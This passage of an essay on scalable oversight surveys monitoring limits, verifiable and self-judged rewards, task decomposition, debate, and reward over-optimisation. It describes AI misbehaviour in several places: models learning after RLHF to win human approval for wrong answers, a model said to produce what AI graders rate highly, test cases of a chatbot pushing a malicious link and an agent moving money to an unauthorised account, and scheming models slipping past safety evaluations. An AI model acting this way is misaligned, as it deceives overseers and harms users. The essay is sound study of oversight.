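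Proposition 1 applies only where such a pair of runs exists, which someone has to establish for each use of a system. No such pair exists when a program checks a formal proof, because the program has access to everything the verdict depends on. The diamond in the vault is a less obvious exception. Li and colleagues count internal states as part of the record, and the system that predicts the camera's pictures is in a different internal state when a thief has left a fake. The evidence is therefore in the record, but nobody knows how to read it. Opening the vault would still show whether the diamond is there, but Proposition 1 doesn't show that anyone has to open it. The proposition also rules out only monitors that are right about every possible run, so a monitor that reads the record and catches most drift may still be worth having.

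### How far apart the checks can be

Li and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide from a system's description, in every case, whether the system will keep its goal forever. They construct systems that run another program and switch goals if that program ever stops. An algorithm that could always predict the switch would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no computer can do. The result doesn't cover restricted kinds of system or a fixed number of steps, but it gives a reason to check systems while they run as well as beforehand.

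To decide how often, suppose each step is correct with probability at least p, given that all the earlier steps were correct. A stretch of L steps is then entirely correct with probability at least p^L. If the designers want this to be at least t before anyone makes corrections, the longest stretch they can allow between checks is

L* = floor(ln t / ln p)

where floor means rounding down to a whole number. With p = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the ratio is −0.693 / −0.0513, or 13.5, so L* is 13. Thirteen steps are all correct at least 51.3% of the time, while for fourteen the guarantee falls to 48.8%. More reliable steps allow much longer stretches, and p = 0.99 gives 68 steps. A stricter target shortens them, and t = 0.9 with p = 0.95 gives only two.

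With a target of 0.5, each stretch can have up to a 50% chance of containing an error, so the checks have a lot to fix. Suppose each check corrects an existing error 99% of the time and never spoils correct work. A task of 100 steps then needs eight checks, and the chance that any of them leaves an error behind is at most 3.8%. If the checks correct nothing, dividing the task into stretches does not make success more likely, although L* is still 13.

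The formula therefore helps to space out outside checks but can't replace them, because someone has to measure p against a trustworthy standard. Suppose a judge overlooks most mistakes and so believes that 99% of steps are correct, when the true figure is 95%. She will place her checks 68 steps apart, and the guarantee for a whole stretch will be about 3% instead of the 50% she wanted.

### Information and authority

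Neither proof requires the missing information to come from a person. A sensor, a database or an authenticated address can distinguish two runs as well as a human can. The claim in Li and colleagues' title, that human judgement can't be eliminated, depends on a different argument. They argue that when an AI system serves human purposes, people or institutions must keep the authority to set and revise its goals, even if machines do all the routine checking. They define the goal as whatever standard the authorised person or institution sets, so the human role comes from their definition rather than from the mathematics.

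There is a reasonable case for this claim, but it is normative. Even if a model could predict perfectly which transit design a city council would choose, its prediction would not be a decision by the council. The claim also fits how responsibility is assigned. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that the airline allowed claims for a discounted fare after the trip, and a tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Still, someone who thinks that only good results matter could accept the proofs and let a machine choose the goals. Authorising a goal also does not make it a good one, and Li and colleagues leave the question of which goals are good to society.

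### Rewards from checkable outcomes

The most successful outside references in training let a program check the model's answers. The reference may be a known solution, a set of tests or a formal proof checker, and the model can train on a vast number of attempts that nobody reads. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 both became strong at mathematics and programming partly through this kind of training. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys how rewards have moved away from human ratings.

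In one widely used method, group relative policy optimisation, the model answers the same question several times and each answer gets

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are correct and correct answers earn 1 while wrong ones earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Although six of the eight answers are wrong, training with the checker still makes correct answers more likely, which a vote among the model's own answers might not have done. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

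Yang and colleagues say that such checks don't cover tasks such as creative writing, open-ended questions and complicated work by AI agents, because several different results may be good and their quality depends on context or distant consequences. Even where a check exists, it may cover only part of the task's purpose. A program could confirm that every trial in the drug summary exists and that every figure matches its source, but not that the summary weighs the trials sensibly. A model trained only on the first two checks might produce an accurate list of figures that no doctor can use.

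Tasks whose success is easy to verify can leave out much of research and office work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, acknowledge rapid progress on such tasks but see a "growing chasm" between them and open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

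The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They note that most benchmarks contain only tasks that are easy to grade. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, similarly argues that mechanical scoring selects for cut-and-dried tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the newer models Epoch tested in November met the standard for an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

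Eleven tasks at one organisation are a small sample, and these results don't show that training on checkable rewards caused the gap, since open-ended work may be harder. But people grading the work by hand found a large difference that the index didn't show. The evidence that checkable tests leave something out therefore came from human judgement, which weakens the case for doing without it.

### Written principles applied by a model

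Where no program can check the result, developers can write down what they want and have a model apply it. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the best-known version, constitutional AI, in 2022. People write a list of principles, for example that an answer should not help anyone do harm. A model criticises its own answers against a principle, rewrites them and learns from the rewrites. Then a model reads pairs of answers and picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle, and these choices train a reward model. In the original version, the model's choices replaced human comparisons only for harm, and people still compared answers for helpfulness.

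The principles come from outside the judge in that people wrote them before seeing the answers, and anyone can read and dispute them. But a model has to interpret a principle such as "avoid harm" for each answer, and that model learned from human writing and often from human ratings. If it shares a mistake with the model being trained, the principle may not expose the mistake.

A model may also read an instruction and fail to follow it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models judge research proposals using the same written rubric as human experts. The rubric told judges not to concentrate on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models did. Their written justifications suggest that the question drove 42% of their judgements when both proposals answered the same one, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different ones. Hiding the question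 improved the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points, though this was tested on only 18 pairs. The written principle was sound but the models misapplied it, and a developer could discover this only by comparing them with other judges.

### Models that judge themselves

Some methods do without written principles too. Yang and colleagues describe rewards based on how certain a model is of its answer, or on how many of its attempts agree. These rewards require almost no resources and work on questions whose answers nobody knows.

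Suppose the reward is 1 for agreeing with the majority and 0 otherwise, and that five of eight attempts give the same wrong answer, two give the correct one and one gives something else. The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so the formula for advantages gives each wrong answer in the majority 0.77 and each correct answer −1.29. Training then pushes the model towards the majority's wrong answer, and the more it does so, the more unanimous the next vote will be. If the five matching answers had been correct, the same rule would have made the model more reliable. Rewarding agreement makes a model more consistent in whatever it already tends to believe, but doesn't test whether the belief is true.

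Yang and colleagues warn that rewards become more vulnerable to miscalibration, correlated errors and exploitation as they depend less on independent evidence. They also describe a failure in which a model, its judge and the source of its practice tasks adapt to one another, so that the judge's scores can keep rising while performance by any independent standard stagnates or falls. In Li and colleagues' terms, the records of a loop that is only drifting may then look very similar to those of one that is improving.

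Li and colleagues cite experiments in which models sometimes changed correct answers to wrong ones when asked to reconsider. Stopping the model as soon as it reaches the right answer avoids this, but whoever decides when to stop must already know the right answer, so the test no longer measures whether the model can correct itself.

A related problem affects models that learn from text written by earlier models. In an experiment published in 2024, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned successive generations of a small language model, each on its predecessor's output. Models that kept 10% of the original data predicted real text better than models that kept none, but they also made twice as many passes over their data, so the original text may not explain the whole difference. Later work found that errors can stay bounded if each generation trains on all the real and synthetic data accumulated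 so far. This suggests that keeping real data in the training set matters more than excluding all synthetic data.

The models in Epoch's November tests preferred their own output to better human work. Used as a reward, this preference would favour output that resembled the judge's own, including its faults, and would give lower scores to human work that could have corrected them. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, has the impression that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not it matches what the user intended. This is one commentator's impression, not a measurement, but one would expect such behaviour from a model that had learned from graders of this kind.

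### When experts are the only standard

Research proposals are hard to check against an outside reference, because nobody knows how a project will turn out until someone carries it out. Much automated research so far has been in fields with clear measures of success, such as mathematics, where an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry in 2026. Research on AI safety often has no such measure. In a post about the benchmark, Anthropic says that human judgement has to serve as the ground truth for the tasks that are hardest to verify, but that people often disagree.

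Baig and colleagues measured how often researchers agree on which of two proposals for safety research is better. A model wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers judging each proposal. At first, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Among judgements in which they reported strong confidence after discussion, agreement rose to 68%.

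To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. On the 92 remaining pairs, other researchers' scores favored the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, favored it 60% of the time, and no other model was clearly better than chance. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' estimated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points.

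A model that guessed on 92 pairs would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so the benchmark can't distinguish a slightly useful judge from a useless one. Fable 5 did improve from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer, which suggests that some of the gap could close. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither the models nor the researchers had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

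Showing models examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models' written justifications often relied on simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Even without training, those models were learning about the judges, much as the sceptics would predict.

Some evidence supports the other side. The start-up Inherent trained a relatively small model to supervise larger ones as they do research, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 469*, reports early signs that it has research taste. But supporting that claim requires a measure of taste, and other benchmarks show how hard it is to find one that doesn't depend on an expert's impression. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, a much larger sample than 92 pairs, but its labels are reviewers' scores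 for soundness. *TastyBench* (2025) instead uses how quickly a paper gathers citations. This is a measured outcome, but it also reflects fashion and reputation, and the benchmark's creators suspect it is a flawed proxy.

### Judgement removed and judgement moved

Someone chose to count citations, just as someone chose the tests for a program and wrote the principles for a constitution. Yang and colleagues sort training methods into five levels by how much people must keep supplying while the system learns. At the lowest level, people judge each output, and at the highest, a system produces its own tasks and rewards. They note that even a system at the highest level may still use human goals, data or tools.

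The number of human judgements needed can fall greatly. Suppose programmers write ten tests for each of 500 problems, and a model makes a million attempts. The programmers have made 5,000 judgements about what a correct program does, instead of a million judgements about particular programs. They made these judgements before the attempts existed, so the attempts could not have influenced them, and colleagues can inspect and correct the tests. This removes much of the circularity of influence, at least until the programmers start revising the tests in response to what the model produces.

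But each mistake in a test affects many more attempts, because a faulty test rewards the same wrong behaviour every time. Such faults are common even in tests that specialists publish. Epoch reached verdicts on four new benchmarks in October 2026 and rated three of them as flawed (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Those verdicts were also judgements, though about a few benchmarks rather than every answer a model gave.

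In the drug example, a large trial that follows patients for years can count strokes without relying on what the reader thinks of the drug. If the drug also causes bleeding, the trial can count the bleeds too, but somebody has to decide how many prevented strokes would justify one serious bleed. The circularity of standard then affects only that decision instead of the whole question, which is real progress when the question is mostly factual.

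The researchers who judged the safety proposals had both kinds of disagreement. Baig and colleagues traced 17% of the disagreements to someone misreading a proposal, 9% to someone not knowing of earlier work, and 23% to different expectations about matters of fact, such as how well a technique would generalise. Together these make up about half of the disagreements, and a second reading, a literature search or an experiment could in principle settle them. Another 21% arose because the researchers valued or combined importance, tractability and novelty differently. An experiment can't settle those until someone has decided what the research is for.

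## Do hard tasks break into parts that people can judge?

The researchers who disagreed about proposals for safety research were weighing importance, tractability and novelty at once. Under decomposition, different people would judge each of these, and someone would combine their answers. That helps only if the smaller questions are easier than the original question, answering them still serves its purpose, and correct answers to them combine into a correct answer to it.

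Amplification, in which the overseer delegates subtasks to copies of the model in training, depends heavily on these conditions. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, concluded that amplification should produce systems as useful as those from competing methods if people can always break a task they can't do into easier ones. Only the people who supply the training data need this ability. But amplification will fall short on any tasks that require flashes of insight that a tree of people dividing up the work can't reproduce.

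### Small questions that stay hard

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, ran the first substantial trials with people. Ought (2018) used *factored cognition* to mean dividing a difficult question among people or programs that each handle a small piece without knowing the whole question. In relay programming, one of Ought's factored cognition experiments, programmers took turns working on a mathematical puzzle. Each had a few minutes, then left notes in a shared document for the next person.

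One participant later said they spent most of a turn trying to catch up. People repeated each other's work until someone ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle alone. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had predicted much of this, because explaining a half-solved problem is slow even between two copies of the same person. He would have been more optimistic if each programmer had worked for half an hour, so the failure may have come more from the very short turns than from decomposition in general.

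Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that the organisation switched from splitting tasks to splitting their evaluation because tasks of any interesting complexity needed extremely large trees of subtasks, and because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of an album, but she could read at most 650 characters, so she never saw the whole review. Two experts who had read it gave her different answers, one honest and one meant to fool her, and neither expert could misquote the review. She could ask up to six questions, and each went to a new judge, who again had to choose between an honest answer and a misleading one.

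Ought did not show that breaking hard tasks into parts worked reliably. In an extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions for over two months without settling the original question. Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as people took part, but both participants and staff struggled to invent them.

In the next, simpler experiment, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false (Ought, 2020). The expert then argued for the claim using subclaims, each supported by quotations, and another expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw a single step and decided either whether the quotations supported a subclaim or whether the subclaims, if true, supported the main claim. Several people judged every step, and a claim passed only if they accepted all of its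 steps.

Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, the method classified 69% of 49 claims correctly. It accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and rejected 24 of the 25 false ones. But the researchers chose the rule for combining judgements after seeing the results, and other reasonable rules gave 59% or 55%. A simpler version without subclaims reached 65%, so there is little evidence that the extra layer helped. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) reported these results, and Wei Dai commented that they did not seem very conclusive. Ought hoped that trees five layers deep would do better, but it had already ended these experiments and went on to build a forecasting tool.

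Under one of the rules, nine false claims passed, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message was spreading around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see the film spread. They didn't establish that he was excited about the politics, and he actually cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could respond only with quotations, which can't show that evidence is missing.

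True claims often failed for a related reason. A reviewer can show that a film is good by describing its scenes for a paragraph, without saying so in any one sentence. Each step in these trees was shorter than the review, but the judge still had to decide whether evidence supported a conclusion, which was the hard part of the original question.

### What the split leaves out

A question can also become easier because it no longer includes the part that mattered. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise novels far longer than it could process at once. The model summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had a summary of the whole book. At each level, people compared the model's summaries, judging them only against the text it had just been given. The people whose comparisons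 were used for training didn't have to read a whole book, which would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgement.

Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rate the summaries out of seven. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six and just over 15% scored five, and human-written summaries sometimes received the same scores. This was a real success for decomposition on a task that divides naturally into parts. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones and often read like lists of events.

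Splitting the book caused some of the errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model was given only the passage and described it as a marriage proposal. A judge who read only that passage would have had no reason to object. Wu and colleagues also describe a subtler problem, in which love or resentment builds up through details that are each too minor to include in a chapter summary. The summary of the book can then miss its main theme even if every chapter summary is good.

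Whereas Wu and colleagues divided books by a fixed rule, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used a model to choose the parts in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, divided each question into an average of about nine subtasks and answered them. A person helped with any subtask on which the model's confidence was below 80%, and the model then combined all the answers into one. Xu and colleagues recruited ordinary people online and compared this method with unaided human judgement on the 122 test questions where the model's confidence was lowest.

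| Type of question | People alone | With delegated subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that require several searches | 45% | 55% |
| Reading long stories | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Very hard academic questions | 0% | 18% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 28% | 26% |
| Graduate-level science | 50% | 8% |
| Deception: a chatbot with a hidden agenda | 57% | 0% |
| Deception: an agent that secretly sabotages its task | 17% | 0% |
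| Deception: a chatbot that promotes a falsehood | 100% | 0% |

The factual questions suit decomposition. To find out who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born, someone can look up the year and then the winner. The model sent nearly half of these subtasks to people, and the combined method beat both people alone and the model alone, which scored 30%. The improvement in reading is weaker evidence, even though it looks larger. The model sent people only 0.5% of the reading subtasks, and the combined method only matched the model's unaided score. The improvement on academic questions was two more correct answers.

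Every answer on deception was wrong. In one conversation, an AI tutor giving gardening advice tried to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split this into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, but none was to check whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another case, an agent moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered them all confidently, and passed none to a person.

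There were at most ten such conversations of each kind, so the percentages are rough, but the cause is visible in the subtasks. On a larger set of conversations with a hidden agenda, people who read the whole exchange were right 83% of the time, slightly more often than the model, so an inability to recognise deception doesn't explain the result. If the delegated method had supplied a training signal, a model could have earned full marks for sound gardening advice that included a malicious link.

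Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model to ask directly about the purpose, for example whether the assistant's behaviour in each part of a conversation fits its stated goal. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had a model explain how each subtask served the overall goal, and people's accuracy across a wider set of safety tasks was 64.5%, compared with 62.5% unaided. But such instructions help most when someone already knows what to look for, and an overseer who knows to ask about malicious links has already done the hardest part of the decomposition.

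### Letting opponents choose the parts

Another remedy is to give a model an incentive to point out what the split has missed. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two copies of a model to argue for opposing answers before a human judge, and rewarding the winner. Suppose one debater says trams will cost the city less than buses. The other replies that the estimate ignores the cost of closing the main street for two years. They then argue about the closure, and perhaps about a single contract for the work, until the disagreement is small enough for the judge to decide.

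Debate is a form of decomposition in which the opponents choose the parts. If each question splits into five others, the fifth level has 3,125 questions, but a debate follows only one path down to one of them. Irving and his co-authors proved that with perfect debaters, a judge who can make only quick checks could correctly settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The result depends on the honest debater being able to find the flaw in a dishonest argument.

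Barnes and Christiano found that breaking a hard task into parts that people can judge often fails. In *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), they drew on debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater could give a long argument for a false conclusion, with an error that neither side could locate. Suppose the argument has 100 steps and exactly one is false, but all of them look equally plausible. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, so she knows that some step is false too. If she can challenge only one step, she has a 1% chance of picking the false one. The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because a sound argument with 100 steps may look the same to the judge and both debaters.

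Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras offered a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). A prover breaks a claim into steps, and an estimator gives each step a probability instead of saying which one is false. The prover then picks a step and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. If neither side knows where the error is, the prover can't reliably show that the estimator's probabilities are wrong, so the estimator can defend the truth without finding the error.

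The guarantee covers only *stable* arguments, in which small errors in the probabilities of the steps make little difference to the probability of the conclusion. A chain of 100 independent steps that must all hold is not stable. The conclusion has a probability of about 90% if each step has a probability of 99.9%, but only about 37% if each has 99%. An honest prover therefore needs a stable argument, and nobody has shown that every important truth has one.

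Debate has mostly helped human judges in trials, though on easier material. Michael and colleagues reported in 2023 that people who could not read a story answered questions about it correctly 84% of the time after a debate between two human experts, compared with 74% after talking to one expert who might be lying. In 2024, Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters, and human judges reached 88%, compared with 60% without any help. In 2025, Rahman and colleagues tested disputed claims about COVID-19 and again found people more accurate after a debate than with a single AI adviser. In the reading experiments, as in Ought's, the judges could rely on verified quotations from the text, an outside reference that leaves a liar much less room than an argument with 100 uncheckable steps would. These trials support debate as a way of finding evidence in a document, but they don't show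 that it works against obfuscated arguments.

### Putting the answers back together

Even if every part gets a correct answer, someone has to combine the answers. Under Ought's rule, one mistaken rejection was enough to fail a sound argument. In the trial by Wu and colleagues, errors at each level carried over to the next, and ratings for whole-book summaries were well below those for any of the separate levels. Xu and colleagues found a similar problem with graduate-level science, where the model sometimes answered every subtask confidently but wrongly, and the final step could not catch the errors.

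Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that recombination is a problem even without such mistakes. One co-author, Geoffrey Irving, worked on both versions of debate and so has reason to want decomposition to succeed. The paper considers a plan for AI agents to do AI safety research and then combine the findings into an overall estimate of whether the next model is safe. That estimate requires many *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

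Some parts of such a task are still fuzzy after it is split. One subtask might be to decide how relevant an experiment on a small model is to a much larger one. Protocols such as debate and amplification rely on one person being able to judge each subtask correctly, but experts may disagree about this one, much as the ten researchers disagreed about proposals. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting a task is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how far that holds for safety research.

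Their other objection is that the answers to some parts are probabilities that depend on one another. In their example, ten papers all suggest that a new model is not *scheming*, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of its own, but all ten rest on the same assumption about how models behave. Some invented numbers show how much a shared assumption can matter.

Suppose there is a 50% chance beforehand that the model is scheming. Each paper reports that the model passed a different test, and a model that isn't scheming always passes. The shared assumption has a 90% chance of being right. If it is right, a scheming model has a 50% chance of passing each test, independently of the others. If it is wrong, a scheming model passes every test. Someone who judges one paper calculates the chance that a scheming model would pass as

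0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55

By Bayes's rule, one passed test lowers the probability of scheming from 50% to 0.55 / 1.55, or about 35%, and all ten judges can do this calculation correctly.

If the person at the top treats the papers as independent, she calculates the chance that a scheming model would pass all ten tests as 0.55¹⁰, or 0.0025. The probability of scheming then appears to be 0.25%, or about 1 in 400. But the assumption is either right for all ten papers or wrong for all ten, so the true chance of passing them all is

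0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 × 1 = 0.101

and the probability of scheming is 0.101 / 1.101, or 9.2%. That is about 36 times higher than the first estimate, although nobody made a mistake about any paper. More papers of the same kind could never bring it below 9.1%. One study that confirmed the assumption would reduce it to 0.1%.

Decomposition makes this mistake easy to make. Someone who reads only one paper can't tell that nine others share its assumption, and someone who receives only ten percentages can't see the assumption at all. The same could happen with ten drug trials that all relied on one faulty method of diagnosing strokes. One could add a subquestion about what the papers have in common, and safety engineers already draw networks showing which pieces of evidence depend on which. Bowkis and colleagues think such techniques may help, but warn that some shared assumptions will be unknown,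 and that a group of papers can be dependent even when every pair in it is independent.

Another response is to rely on a few important papers, which leaves fewer connections to track. But if an AI agent chooses the papers, people have to trust its judgement about which ones matter. Bowkis and colleagues instead suggest training agents to produce a small set of new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. A separate model would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its success would measure how much those studies had captured. People would have less to check, though a shared mistake in the original research could carry over into the new studies.

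### Whether groups of people can do this at all

In 2022 John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, compared HCH, Christiano's ideal in which a person consults endless copies of herself, to an infinite bureaucracy. He argued that companies had already tested whether intellectual work can be divided into independent pieces. They have strong reasons to divide it, and in his experience they do it badly, even when the employees are decent people trying to help. He said the piece was a deliberately uncharitable account of his intuitions, not his considered view, but he defended its main points at length in the discussion that followed.

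One of his examples is a business owner who needs a contract but doesn't know the law, and whose lawyer doesn't know what she wants. An owner with legal training would usually get a better contract than the two of them together, even though people have tried for centuries to close this gap and could make plenty of money by doing so. A commenter who had worked on laser systems described a similar pattern among engineers. Sometimes the best way to solve a problem with the laser was to change the software. Ten people could therefore design a device together only if they kept explaining things to one another until each understood most of it, and a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would have failed.

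Wei Dai, who is sceptical of HCH for other reasons, replied that economists usually attribute organisations' inefficiency to their members' conflicting interests, and that copies of one person would have no such conflicts. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Members of a group need to know which work was useful, and that is hard to find out even if nobody is trying to take undue credit.

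Shah gave two further reasons why AI copies might do better. If every member of the group is the same model, developers have to teach it an elaborate way of working together only once, whereas a company has to train each employee. The group could also be far larger than any company. If each copy asks two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ agents. Wentworth accepted the point about training, and said researchers should therefore already be testing such methods on people. He rejected the point about size, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

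Wentworth also worried about which answers would travel up such a tree. Suppose it has a million members, and one answer in a thousand is false but unusually persuasive. Of those thousand answers, the ones that persuade the most readers get furthest. Nobody has to intend to deceive, just as training can exploit a judge's weaknesses without anyone planning it. Hubinger had hoped that developers could prevent this because they control the behaviour of everyone in the tree. Another commenter asked whether it would help to let people in the tree run experiments, and Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic if they could. Experiments would give people at many points in the tree something outside it to check answers against.

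These arguments weaken the claim that every problem can be factored, but they don't show that none can, and Wentworth himself cites assembly lines and competitive markets as successes. He worries that making advanced AI safe involves many subproblems, and that a single one that is hard to split could ruin the result. Amplification can still work when a problem splits inefficiently, but not when splitting the problem loses its purpose, as happened with the gardening conversation.

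Eliezer Yudkowsky made a different objection in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He doubted that any concrete version of amplification could meet all of its requirements at once, since Christiano's answer to one difficulty often seemed to make another worse. In the copy published by MIRI, he also argues that a system made of well-meaning parts can still pursue a bad end. For example, many people could each carry out a small step of Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced numerical method for training neural networks. If none of them understood the method, they couldn't tell whether the system they were jointly running was being put to good or evil use.

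Christiano hoped that if each person in the tree tries to keep the overseer informed and in control, the tree as a whole will do so too. This is narrower than the general claim that good parts make a good whole, which he has not relied on. But someone who doesn't understand a calculation can't tell anyone what it is for. She could refuse to take part, though that brings back the trade-off Christiano acknowledged for a guarded Hugh.

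Christiano had also offered AlphaGo as a model of how amplification improves a system. AlphaGo's search examines many possible continuations from a position, and the network then learns from the result. Yudkowsky pointed out that people understand why looking further ahead tends to find better moves in Go, but nobody has a comparable explanation of why splitting a question about economic policy should reliably lead to a better answer.

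### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive trial would need hard questions with known answers that neither the judges nor the model had seen. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that are easy for an expert to judge but hard for everyone else, and research projects that finished after the model's training data ended. Ajeya Cotra had earlier proposed a similar test, known as sandwiching, in which non-experts work with a model and experts check how well they did.

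For each question, one group would judge the whole case with a model's help, a second would spend the same total time judging it in parts, and a third would judge a debate about it. The researchers would vary the depth of the trees from one layer to five or more. They would also need someone working against the judges, since a method can look reliable until someone searches for its weaknesses. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, helped by AI agents, tries to find them. Some collections should contain papers that share a false assumption that can't be detected from any single paper.

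The trial would have to be much larger than those so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 70% accuracy, it would need about 350 questions in each group. Ought used 49 claims, and Xu and colleagues used 122 questions across eight datasets.

If accuracy kept rising as the trees got deeper, and the judges' stated probabilities remained correct when the papers shared an assumption, decomposition would have passed its most important test. If judging in parts did no better than spending the same time on the whole, or if deeper trees made people more confident but no more accurate, judges would need better information more than smaller questions. Either result would apply only to questions whose answers the researchers can withhold. They could test whether people correctly predict a tram line's cost, but not whether people weigh passengers' comfort correctly against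 that cost.

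## Does training exploit the judge's mistakes?

Even a judge with good help will misjudge some outputs. Training favours whatever scores highest, so a mistake that hardly matters in one answer can matter a great deal when training reinforces other answers that benefit from it.

Suppose 1% of a model's drug summaries are wrong in a way that makes the judge score them above every correct one. Someone who takes the first summary gets a wrong one 1% of the time. Someone who generates n summaries and keeps the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-n sampling, gets a wrong one whenever the batch contains any:

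P(wrong) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

This comes to 9.6% for ten summaries, 63% for 100 and 99.3% for 500, although the judge is no worse than before.

The example assumes that the summaries are independent, that the wrong ones score higher than all the correct ones, and that nobody corrects the scores. The second assumption matters most. If the wrong summaries score above 90% of the correct ones but below the other 10%, the highest-scoring of ten summaries is wrong 3.7% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 100 is wrong only about once in 50,000, because a large batch almost always contains a correct summary that scores higher. Choosing from a larger batch therefore does harm when the judge gives its very highest scores to wrong summaries.

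The more summaries the search covers, the more of her mistakes the judge has to correct. If she learns to spot half of the wrong summaries, the one she rates highest out of 100 is still wrong 39% of the time. To bring that back to 1%, she would have to go from missing an error in one summary in 100 to missing one in about 10,000.

Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* describes a 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that measured this effect. A large reward model stood in for the human judge and labelled comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimised a policy against the smaller models, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's rose at first and then fell. With bigger reward models, the decline came later and was gentler.

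That experiment concerns a reward model's errors in predicting its judge. The judge's own errors are harder to study, because researchers need human judgements and correct answers to compare them with. The impossibility theorems also don't establish how often training exploits the judge's errors.

### Wrong answers that people approve

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect on people. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Another wrote programs to solve difficult puzzles. Thirty-five hired readers had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. None of them knew whether a model had produced an output before or after RLHF.

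For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general chatbot preferences and the other on judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
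|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

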